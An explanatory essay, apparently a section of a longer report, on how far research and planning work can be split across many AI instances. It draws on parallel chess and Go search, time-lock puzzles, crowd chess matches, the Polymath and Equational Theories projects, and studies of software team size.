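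No proof of this is publicly known, although AI systems settled several related questions in 2026. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. That question had served as a warm-up for the better-known one of whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Neither proof about VP and VNP decides whether P equals NC.

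Fortnow writes in his post that he doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. He compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. A reader replied that AI might soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months or days. The reader was counting total work, while Fortnow was worried about the steps that have to come first.

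Problems that have gone decades without a certain kind of fast parallel method sometimes turn out to have one. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a result posted in June 2026 by Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf. The task is to pair off the members of two lists, such as crews and ships, when only some pairings are acceptable. Computer scientists had known fast parallel methods for this since the 1980s, but those methods all made random choices and had a small chance of failing. The new method needs no randomness.

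A developer with a fixed number of instances can't conclude much from knowing whether a problem is in NC or is P-complete. A problem in NC might need a number of processors that grows as the cube of its size, which is a billion billion processors for a million items. A P-complete problem may still run a thousand times faster on a large team, because membership in NC requires a far larger speedup than that.

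### Puzzles built to take time

In 1996, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a use for work that is hard to divide. Their *time-lock puzzles* keep a message sealed until someone has computed for roughly a chosen length of time. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a large number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, as many times as the puzzle requires. The last remainder unlocks the message.

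With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The cycle is short because 77 is tiny; real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits. The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2 to the power 1,024. Since 77 is 7 × 11, the remainders after dividing powers of 2 by 77 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the setter can get the same answer by calculating only 2 to the power 4, which is 16.

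A solver who doesn't know the two factors has to do the squarings in order, because each needs the result of the one before. A million workers can speed this up a little by dividing the work within each squaring. They could also try to factor n, a task that divides well, so the puzzle's creator must choose an n large enough that factoring it takes longer than doing the squarings. Nobody has proved that there is no other parallel shortcut, and such a proof would also show that P and NC differ.

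In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on a single processor core. A second group, using purpose-built hardware, was about to finish after only two months. Both beat the estimate by doing each squaring faster.

### Starting before the answer arrives

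When workers can't divide a chain of steps, they can sometimes begin a later step before they know the result of an earlier one, which computer scientists call *speculative* work. Suppose the foreign minister in the battery project might answer the government's offer in ten ways. While the minister consults the cabinet, ten instances can each draft a second offer for a different answer. When the answer comes, one draft is ready and the other nine are discarded.

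The number of instances needed grows tenfold with each further answer they prepare for. Preparing for every sequence of two answers takes a hundred instances, and every sequence of three takes a thousand. A million instances can cover only six answers ahead, and ten million only seven. If each answer were a plain yes or no, a million could cover nineteen. The same branching limits how far ahead chess programs can search. Preparing in advance also saves only drafting time, since the minister still takes as long over each answer.

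The number of instances needed grows so quickly because each sequence of answers calls for a different next step, but it doesn't always. If the next step depends only on which of ten situations the talks have reached, and not on how they got there, ten instances per stage are enough. Each instance works out where one situation would lead, and joining the results gives the whole course of the talks. This method fails on a time-lock puzzle, where the number of possible situations at each stage has hundreds of digits.

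Good guesses relax the limit further. Suppose the instances guess which of the ten answers will come and are right 90% of the time, independently each time. They can then prepare only for sequences with at most three wrong guesses in twenty answers. A million instances can cover all 846,631 of these sequences, and there is an 87% chance that the real one is among them. If the instances are right 99% of the time and allow for up to two wrong guesses, they can prepare 157 answers ahead with a 79% chance of being ready. Here, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% helps far more than adding another million instances would. An opponent who tries to be unpredictable will lower the accuracy.

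Guessing can let a team split up even work in which each step depends on the one before. If someone guesses the results of a thousand consecutive steps, a thousand workers can each check one step at the same time, and all the results before the first error can be kept. Developers already speed up language models this way, with a small model drafting the next few words and the large model checking them all at once.

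### Simulated teams on random graphs

In a research project, the next step often depends on which of many attempts worked. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated AI agents on random dependency graphs modeled on one such project, a search for a better recipe for training an AI model. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step is a variant of a recipe in the layer above, and nearly half the steps also merge ideas from other earlier recipes, so they must wait for several results. A step takes one unit of time in the top layer and ten in the bottom layer. Chai fitted the pattern of links to two real searches from internal experiments, one for a language model and one for an image generator.

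A variant's value equals its best parent's value plus a random change. Near the top, about five in six variants improve on their parent, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. Chai compared a single agent with several kinds of team. In the standard kind, whenever an agent has no more steps ready to begin, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready.

Chai scored each run on *coverage*, the share of all the steps that the agents finished, and *best score*, the value of the best recipe among those steps. A typical graph's best recipe is worth about 0.83, and about one graph in six contains a recipe worth 0.95 or more. Chai concludes that, under suitable conditions, such simulations can roughly estimate the best structure for a team and how the team's performance grows with its size.

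At Chai's typical settings, the longest chain of steps takes about 94 units of time, and all the steps together take about 3,000. By Brent's bound, four agents that shared results without overhead could finish at least three and a half times as fast as one. No team could be much more than thirty times as fast. The fullest layer holds only about ninety steps, so most of a thousand agents would have nothing to do.

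The best recipe in the simulated language-model search typically lies 94% of the way to the bottom, at the end of a chain of steps that takes more than 80 units of time. A large team can quickly cover the broad upper layers, but it will not find that recipe until an agent gets nearly to the bottom. A single agent that is good at picking promising variants could skip most of the 3,000 units of work, but it would still have to finish every step that the best recipe builds on.

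## How well does planning against an opponent run in parallel?

The agents in Chai's simulated search for a better recipe had no opponent. A planner with an opponent has to consider the likely reply to each move, the answer to that reply, and so on, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous. Programmers have studied this kind of planning most closely in board games, where the rules are exact and two versions of a program can play each other.

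### Skipping moves

Most chess programs descend from a method called *minimax*. The program lists its own moves, the replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, then scores each final position by how good it is for its own side. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the move with the lowest score and its own side picks the one with the highest.

Plain minimax would divide almost perfectly, because workers can score the final positions separately. But it wastes most of its effort, and *alpha-beta* search gets the same answer from far less work. Suppose a player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

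| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | skipped | skipped | at most 3 |
| C | 4 | skipped | skipped | at most 4 |

The program scores all the replies to A and finds that A is worth 5. The first reply to B limits B to at most 3, so B can't beat A whatever the other replies are worth, and the program skips them. It does the same with C, so it scores five positions instead of nine.

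Nine workers could score all nine positions at once and finish in one step instead of five. The speed-up is five rather than nine because four of them score positions that a lone worker would have skipped. They can't tell which positions to skip when they start, because that depends on A's value, which nobody has worked out yet. Three workers who take one move each need three steps, a speed-up of 1.7. If all three start on A and two of them then take B and C, they need only two steps.

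Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, analysed how much such a search can skip. With b moves at every turn and a depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), the smallest possible number of final positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The Chess Programming Wiki credits Michael Levin with this formula in 1961. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking six half-moves ahead therefore takes at least 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749 final positions, compared with 1.84 billion for plain minimax.

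The program reaches that minimum only if it examines the best move first at every turn, but it can't know which move is best before it searches. Programs therefore guess the order from shallower searches, and by the 1990s good programs stayed within 50% of the minimum. Even with perfect guesses, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35. If the work could be divided without loss, a million times as much search would let the program look 7.8 half-moves further ahead.

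Modern programs search deeper by skipping moves that merely look bad. Stockfish, a free chess program, won its twelfth engine championship in a row in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The Stockfish wiki page *Useful data* reports that, from the start of a game, version 18 examined 782,174 positions to reach depth 20 and 8,033,656 to reach depth 30. Each extra half-move therefore required only 26% more positions on average. At that rate, a million times as much search would add 59 half-moves. Depth means less in such a program, though, because it abandons most lines long before the stated depth on a guess that they are bad.

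### Sharing out a chess search

A parallel search loses efficiency in several ways. *Search overhead* is the time spent on positions that a single program would have skipped. *Synchronization overhead* is the time spent waiting for another worker's result, and *communication overhead* is the time spent passing results between workers. Reducing one of these overheads often increases another.

One early scheme gave every processor the whole tree and a different guess about the value of the position, since a good guess lets a program skip more of the tree. The speed-up could never exceed about five with any number of processors, because even the processor with the best guess had to search a minimal tree.

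*Young Brothers Wait* follows roughly the rule that worked best for the three workers above. At each position, the program searches the first move before it shares out the others. This reduces search overhead, but processors may sit idle while the first move is unfinished. This is less of a problem in deeper searches because they contain more places to divide the work. In the 1980s, a chess program searching at tournament speed ran 101 times as fast on a 256-processor machine as on one processor. Its speed-up was much lower in quick searches.

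IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chess chips spread over 30 computers. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that a single computer with 24 chips averaged about 18 times the speed of one chip in quiet positions, but only about 7 times in positions full of forcing moves, where each move leaves few sensible replies. They had only indirect evidence for the full machine, which suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in forcing ones, equivalent to about 58 and 38 fully used chips. They thought considerable improvement was plausible, but they had stopped changing the program early in 1997 to avoid new bugs.

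Stockfish used Young Brothers Wait until version 7, which replaced it with *Lazy SMP*. Lazy SMP hardly divides the work. Every thread (a stream of computation, usually one per processor core) runs the full search from the current position. The threads share a large table of results, so each can look up positions that another has already searched. Small differences in timing lead the threads to search different lines of play, and no thread waits for another.

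Lazy SMP worked badly in older programs. Osterlund explains in *Help with LazySMP* that more than 99.9% of the positions those programs searched were useless, and that the method became efficient once programs skipped most moves. Some of the lines the extra threads then examine are ones that other threads skipped by mistake.

Stockfish's developers are still adjusting how much the threads share and how much they differ. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1807* (2025) records a change that made some threads skip less than others. Another change let threads share records of how far their evaluations had been wrong. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260110-1446* (2026) reports that this sharing helped overall but slowed the program on machines with many threads, and that a developer then changed how the program places those records in memory.

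### Twice the threads or twice the time

Chess programmers measure playing strength in Elo points. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, and a 200-point lead means about 76%. The fairest test of a parallel search compares a program running on more threads with the same program given more time.

The Stockfish wiki's older results predate the program's use of a neural network to evaluate positions. In games of about a minute per side, eight threads gained 179 points over one thread, while giving one thread eight times as much time gained 218. *Useful data* reports the ratio of these gains as 82% efficiency. The efficiency is lower when measured by speed. If each doubling of time is worth the same number of points, a gain of 179 points is equivalent to running about 5.5 times as fast, or 69% of the ideal eight.

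A newer test on the same page fixed the number of positions searched instead of the time. A player with 64 threads had to search about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well, which implies a speed-up of about 32. The loss shrank as the searches grew longer. According to the page's extrapolation, more than 300 threads could reach 80% efficiency at championship time limits if the hardware keeps up. Grant (2024), in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, reports from experience with Torch, another leading engine, that doubling the cores was "ALMOST as good as time doublings".

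Yet each doubling tends to add less strength than the last. *Young test shows AMAZING Stockfish progress* (Uski, 2025) quotes an old test of Stockfish 11 in which going from one thread to two added 63 rating points, going from 16 to 32 added 24, and going from 64 to 128 added only 5. In tests published in March 2026, Stockfish 18 rated just 22 points higher on four cores than on one, although it searched four times as many positions a second. About nine games in ten were drawn. The tests did not check whether one core given four times as long would have gained much more. It might not have, so the small gain may have little to do with the difficulty of dividing the search.

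### Sampling instead of listing

Go has far more legal moves than chess, and alpha-beta programs never played it well. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds its tree by repeated trials. In each trial, the program follows the most promising moves to the edge of the tree, adds a new position, estimates its value and updates the average result of every move on the way. The original way to estimate a position was to play random moves to the end of the game. To choose a move during a trial, a common version picks the one with the highest value of

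average result + c √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of trials that have reached the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c sets how much the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Every trial uses the results of earlier trials, so running many at once means choosing with out-of-date averages.

*Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, compares three ways to share the trials. In *leaf parallelization*, one worker chooses a new position and many workers play random games from it. In *root parallelization*, each worker grows a separate tree, and the program adds up the results at the end. In *tree parallelization*, all the workers grow one shared tree. Root parallelization worked best for their program on a 13×13 board with a particular time limit and settings.

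Workers searching a shared tree tend to explore the same line. The usual remedy is *virtual loss*, which counts a loss against a move as soon as a worker starts down it and removes the loss when the real result arrives. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 trials and another 58 of 100. If we ignore the bonus for rarely tried moves, the first four workers start on the first move and lower its record to 60 out of 104, or 57.7%, so the fifth worker takes the second move without a manager assigning it.

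In a 2010 study, Richard Segal ran the Go program Fuego on a simulated ideal machine whose threads shared memory without delay. The search scaled almost perfectly to at least 64 threads with virtual loss, but only to eight without it. The speed-up depended heavily on how long each player had to think. Segal also found an upper bound on how much extra search could improve play, even on a single thread. Others saw a similar effect in the board game Havannah, where a program running 10,000 trials per move beat a copy running 5,000 in only 52% of games.

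Spreading one tree over many separate computers is harder, because messages take time. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo avoided much of the problem by keeping the tree on one machine and sending positions to others for evaluation. In a 2016 paper, David Silver and colleagues rated several versions, with two seconds of thinking time per move:

| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
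| One machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The GPUs (graphics processors) ran the neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Going from one GPU to eight gained 709 points. The main distributed version had 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the eight-GPU machine. It gained another 250 points and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. A later program far surpassed the distributed version on much less hardware.

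### Better judgement or more search

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That older version used 48 such chips. AlphaGo Zero's advantage came mainly from a better neural network, but search still mattered a great deal. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the network's first choice.

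Chess shows the same pattern. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed six times as much time to play about as well as Stockfish 17. In slower games, it needed 16 times as much, according to the Stockfish wiki. In Uski's informal test, a 2025 version on one thread beat the 2016 version on 64 threads by 24 wins to 3, with 40 draws. These comparisons reflect all the improvements in the software, including better rules for skipping moves and better evaluation. The Stockfish team reports that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18. That is about twice what version 18 gained from quadrupling its cores in the March tests, though the openings and time limits may have differed.

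More search helps most when the consequences of a mistake appear within a few moves, as when a piece is about to be captured. Better evaluation helps when the consequences appear further ahead than the program can search, or when every worker misjudges the same kind of position, as copies of one AI model may do if they share blind spots.

A developer can still use many workers to improve the evaluation. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and over the full three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. Those games could run side by side, although each round of training had to build on the network from earlier rounds. The Stockfish project says it trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, a rival program that uses Monte Carlo tree search and a larger network. Many AI instances might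 likewise contribute more by practising on thousands of past negotiations than by searching deeper into the current one.

### From the board to a real conflict

A general or a diplomat has no list of legal moves, and the best option may be one that nobody has thought of, so considering more options at each turn could matter more than looking further ahead. By the minimal-tree formula, a million times as much search could examine 3,500 options at each of six turns instead of 35. This is probably a better use of a million instances than searching eight half-moves deeper, provided that the instances think of different options and someone can put the good ones first.

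Chess players also see the whole board, whereas a government may not know whether a rival has a secret stockpile. Suppose it thinks the chances are even. An embargo is worth 100 if there is no stockpile and nothing if there is, and talks are the reverse. Opening a new mine is worth 60 either way. One team of instances assumes a stockpile and recommends talks, while another assumes none and recommends the embargo. Neither recommends the mine, although it is worth 60 on average and the other options are worth 50. The teams could fix this by reporting a value for every option, but in a longer plan each team would also assume that it knew the truth at every later decision.

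Bluffing makes the parts depend on one another even more. In poker, whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent would make the same bet with a weak hand, and that depends on what else the opponent could do with that hand. One worker can't work out the value of calling without knowing the strategy for other parts of the game. Programs can handle this when the rules are known. Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Its basic strategy was computed in eight days on one 64-core server.

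Game programs also have a perfect simulator, because the rules determine what each move does, whereas a government has to predict how others will respond. If its model is right 95% of the time at each half-move, independently, a line of six half-moves has a 74% chance of being right throughout, but a line of fourteen has only a 49% chance. More instances searching the same model would not improve those odds. Crisis analysis also has no close equivalent to Stockfish's shared table. Two threads can detect that they have reached exactly the same position, but two instances analysing a crisis may describe it differently and disagree about whether a result carries over.

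The opponent can add computing power too, and a lead in search does not always produce wins. In the March 2026 tests, going from one core to two gained 12 points, enough to raise an even score to about 52%. In Grant's tests of Torch, doubling the time gained 87 points, enough to raise it to 62%. The starting positions may partly explain the difference. John Kominek, replying to Grant, suggested that the Torch games began from openings close to the line between a win and a draw for White, and Grant agreed with his analysis. Even from these openings, the weaker side could usually draw when it had White, however much time its opponent had. The lead therefore levelled off near 190 points, the level it had reached when one side had 32 times as much time as the other. If real conflicts work similarly, extra planning would matter most when a small advantage could decide the outcome, and much less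 against a rival who only needs to avoid losing.

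## What do large human collaborations show about dividing intellectual work?

Large groups of people have tackled problems far less tidy than a search tree, and several left detailed public records of who did what. These groups are an imperfect guide to what copies of an AI could do, because people have to learn a problem first, communicate slowly and sometimes lose interest.

### Crowds against a champion

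In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game on a Microsoft website against the World Team, which anyone could join. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) explains that the sides moved on alternate days and that four young coaches independently recommended moves to the World Team. Under the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), voters could back a coach's move or one of their own, and the move with the most votes was played. Accounts of the game usually put the number of participants above 50,000. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months.

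The World Team divided the search for moves but mostly left the choice to one person. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move that 15-year-old Irina Krush recommended, even when the other coaches or a group of grandmasters disagreed. Kasparov said he had really been playing Krush's management company. Michael Nielsen offers a different explanation in *Kasparov versus the World*: much stronger players began sending Krush their ideas, so she knew more of the arguments than anyone else and could choose better than they could.

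The arrangement broke down at move 51, when a move backed by published analysis narrowly lost the vote to one with almost no analysis behind it. Someone claimed on a bulletin board to have stuffed the ballot box.

Magnus Carlsen played a similar game in 2025 against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the pieces behind the pawns began in a shuffled order, which made memorised openings useless. The crowd forced a draw by repetition after 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Carlsen called the crowd's play very sound but not the most enterprising. A majority vote might well produce that style, because few voters will back a risky move they don't understand, but one game isn't enough evidence of this. The crowd also had advisers, called mentors in The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*.

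Neither match shows how much having many players helped, because there was no comparison with one strong player, or a group of five, who had the same 24 hours for each move. Krush's part in the 1999 game suggests that a small group with good access to everyone's ideas might have done about as well.

### A production line for prime numbers

Voting works for chess because a move is a single choice from a short list. A proof has many parts that must fit together. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether a crowd could write one. He chose a theorem about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. In enough dimensions, marking a fixed percentage of the cells, however small, always completes a line. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof and wanted a more elementary one.

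*A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), the project's own paper, describes how participants posted their thoughts as they had them in the comments on Gowers's blog. After about six weeks they had a convincing outline of the proof. Gowers and Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and some 800 substantive comments over 37 days. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) reports that a small fraction of contributors, notably Gowers and his fellow mathematician Terence Tao, wrote most of the content. Yet almost everyone contributed something that influenced the proof.

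The eighth of these Polymath projects set out to lower a bound on the gaps between primes, and kept a running record of the best value so far. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. His method slides a pattern of k whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6, along the number line. Patterns like 0, 2, 4 are excluded because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. If k is large enough, any allowed pattern will catch at least two primes infinitely often, and those primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide. The project could therefore lower the bound by proving that a smaller k works, or by finding a narrower pattern for the same k.

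*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the recollections of participants, who published under that shared name. Tao recalls five groups working like a factory production line. Two groups improved estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined those estimates. A fourth converted the result into a pattern size, k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. The groups needed to pass on only an estimate or a number, not the whole argument behind it.

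| Stage | k | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's paper | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Small improvements by individuals | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| Early numerical work on k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| A better formula for k | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| End of June 2013 | below 1,000 | below 7,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

In the six-step job for the ministry, nobody could start the draft until the surveys were finished. The five Polymath groups depended on one another in much the same order, but they could all work at once because Zhang had already completed a full, if wasteful, version of the proof, and each group improved its own part of it. A team writing the first proof of a theorem often has no complete version to start from.

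Even so, the work had a bottleneck by the end of June. Improving most of the estimates no longer lowered the bound, and only one type of estimate still offered major gains. The search for patterns had also become routine, because a database supplied the narrowest known pattern for any k up to 5,000. Wouter Castryck, who had joined the pattern group, was a little disappointed when k fell so far that the group's methods were no longer needed.

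The project drew a large audience but had only "a dozen or two" active participants, by Tao's estimate. Its final paper was 163 pages long, and no one had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked the paper line by line, found only one minor mathematical mistake, although the referees found a few more. He thought a similar paper written "without a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have had serious problems.

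While the participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 600. He had not taken part in the project and had meant to keep his own research away from closely related topics. He returned to an idea he had tried months earlier and found a way to change the method so that it no longer needed the new estimates, the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound to 246 in about eight months.

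The Polymath8 group was very good at improving an existing method, while Zhang and Maynard each found the new methods alone. A larger group probably would not have lowered the bound on prime gaps from 4,680 to 600 by refining the same estimates, since further gains already looked very hard to find. More people trying different approaches might have found Maynard's idea sooner.

### Twenty-two million small problems

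Polymath participants had to read one another's comments, which would be impossible with millions of results. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, organized the work differently. It studied *magmas*, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule may obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means that the order of the two members doesn't matter. For each of the 4,694 simplest laws, the project tried to determine whether a magma that obeys it must also obey each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions.

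*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people from different countries and professions, many of whom did not know one another, worked together without the usual trust between co-authors. Contributors had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They claimed tasks on a web page, and software prevented anyone else from claiming the same task. Automatic checks ran on each proof before a maintainer reviewed it. A project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same system.

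Most of the work was pooled, in Thompson's sense, because contributors rarely had to wait for one answer before working on another. The answers were also easy to combine. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. The contributors needed formal proofs of only about 600,000 answers, and a program could work out the other 21 million from those.

Any magma that obeys one law but not another shows that the first doesn't imply the second, so a single magma could settle thousands of questions. A computer search through all 4.3 billion combination rules for sets of two to four members found 524 magmas that together settled 13.6 million questions, or 62% of the total. The search took 165 hours of processor time, so 165 processors could have done it in about an hour. Sets of five members have some 300 million billion possible rules, too many for the project to search. But more processors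 might not have helped much, because random samples of these rules settled few questions that smaller sets had left open.

By 16 October, within weeks of the launch, only 362 answers were unknown, fewer than one in 60,000. Proving those and formalizing everything in Lean took until 14 April 2025. About two dozen questions each needed its own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The number of pieces in a job is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take, since a handful of them may account for most of the calendar time. In a related set of questions about finite magmas, the contributors could not settle one question and its mirror image.

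Even with Lean, the project needed people who understood the whole of it. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Maintainers reviewed the definitions, created tasks, helped people who were stuck and repaired the software. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists in a large experiment, and regret starting with too few maintainers. Contributors built a theory of one kind of magma before noticing that Lean's library already had it, and by then replacing their version no longer seemed worth the effort.

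### Why a late project gets later

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of Lean, and managers have long known that adding people can backfire. Frederick Brooks, who had run the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He explained that newcomers need training, which takes time from people who already know the work, that somebody has to divide the remaining work again, and that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly as the square of the number of people. He added that some tasks can't be divided at all, just as a pregnancy takes nine months however many women take part.

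Suppose three programmers have six person-months of work left and will finish in two months. Their manager adds three more, each of whom needs a month of training from one of the original three, so nobody writes code in the first month. In the second, six trained people do the six person-months of work. The project still finishes in two months, or later if the six spend any time redividing the work or explaining things to one another.

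If the programmers were instances of an AI, a developer could copy the three that already knew the code. All six could start at once and finish in a month if the remaining work could be split evenly among them. Copying would remove the need to train new programmers, but someone would still have to redivide the work, and some tasks would still have to be done in order.

Brooks recommended a "surgical team," in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everyone else supports them.

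### Do bigger software teams produce more?

Brooks was writing from experience. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect in open-source software, where anyone can see who changed the code and when. Two groups with ties to the university ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, measured output in 164 open-source projects over five-day windows. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. They suggested that one person's contribution may prompt others, as when a new feature leads somebody to fix a bug in it. Alternatively, a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The effect weakened in larger groups and disappeared somewhere above 30 to 50 active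 developers.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 larger projects and found that average output per person fell as teams grew. According to figures quoted in Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), the average number of contributions per active developer fell by about 15% each time a team doubled in size. Team size explained only about a sixth of the variation. Maillart and Sornette objected that averages mislead when a few people do most of the work, and that they and Scholtes's group had studied projects of different sizes.

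The choice of projects turned out to explain only part of the conflict. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to both sets of projects and counted those in which output rose more than in proportion to team size:

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sornette's method** | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| **Scholtes's method** | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

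Both methods were biased. Sornette's appears to have kept only periods with a statistically clear trend, which excluded many periods with weak trends. Scholtes's included the first days of each project, when one or two people may upload code they had written earlier, making tiny teams look very productive. Correcting both problems and applying the methods to all the projects halved the gap between the results.

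The two groups also counted teams differently. Scholtes's count includes anyone active in the past 295 days, so 42 volunteers who take turns contributing for a week each form a team of 42. Sornette's count uses a shorter window, so the same team usually has one member. Short windows create another problem, because a busy week before a release may bring in more people and more work from each of them, without either increase causing the other.

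A larger study, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), avoided some of these problems by choosing projects evenly across team sizes. It examined 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, those twice the size produced 22% to 30% less per member, so their total output was only 40% to 56% higher. At that rate, ten times as many people would produce between three and four and a half times as much. Ord's rule for AI agents gives three to five times. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because Ord compared the tokens spent to reach the same performance, while Gote and colleagues measured changes to code.

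Developers also produced less when they spent more of their time editing other people's code. That fits the idea that dependence between the parts slows large teams down, but an observational study can't prove it. Large projects may instead attract more casual contributors or require more careful work per line. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on ten projects with four data-extraction tools. Larger teams had lower productivity with all four, although some other correlations changed considerably.

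A team's head count can also be misleading, because a few members may do most of the work. Gut and Goldman describe a study that calculated an *effective team size* for projects with fewer than 20 contributors. This equals the number of members only if they all do the same amount of work. If one of ten people does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.6. For a given number of members, teams with a smaller effective size were more productive, which broadly fits Brooks's idea of a surgical team.

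### Large teams and new ideas

Lines of code are a poor measure of whether a team has had a good idea. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) tried to measure originality across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They reasoned that a paper that opens a new direction makes later authors stop citing the work before it. Their disruption index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

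where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both it and the works it refers to, and c is the number that cite only those earlier works. If a is 10 and b and c are both 5, D is 0.25. The index tended to fall as teams grew. Small teams more often disrupted a field, while large ones more often developed existing ideas.

Later researchers questioned the index. When a paper has a long reference list, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of its references as well, which lowers D even if the paper is just as original. If a longer reference list moves four papers from a to b in the example, D falls from 0.25 to −0.15. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that reference lists have grown over time, and that accounting for this growth changes the apparent relation between D and team size. Large teams may also choose different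 problems, such as measurements that need a big instrument. In that case, the pattern would not show that adding members makes a team less original.

The Polymath record fits the pattern Wu, Wang and Evans found, but it is a single case. Even if the pattern holds, a developer with a million instances could still find new ideas by running 200,000 teams of five. Running so many teams would not help much unless they thought differently from one another.

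### Which limits would copies share?

The famous collaborations make intellectual work look more divisible than it is. Tao's team chose the Equational Theories Project's problem because it suited work by many people and by computer. The prime-gap project had a single number to improve and nearly independent parts, which Andrew Sutherland, a participant, thought made it a particularly good candidate for collaboration. Several other Polymath projects began just as well and then stalled. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their data, which came from successful projects. None of these collaborations had to wait for a laboratory or a factory, whereas wartime and medical crash programmes do.

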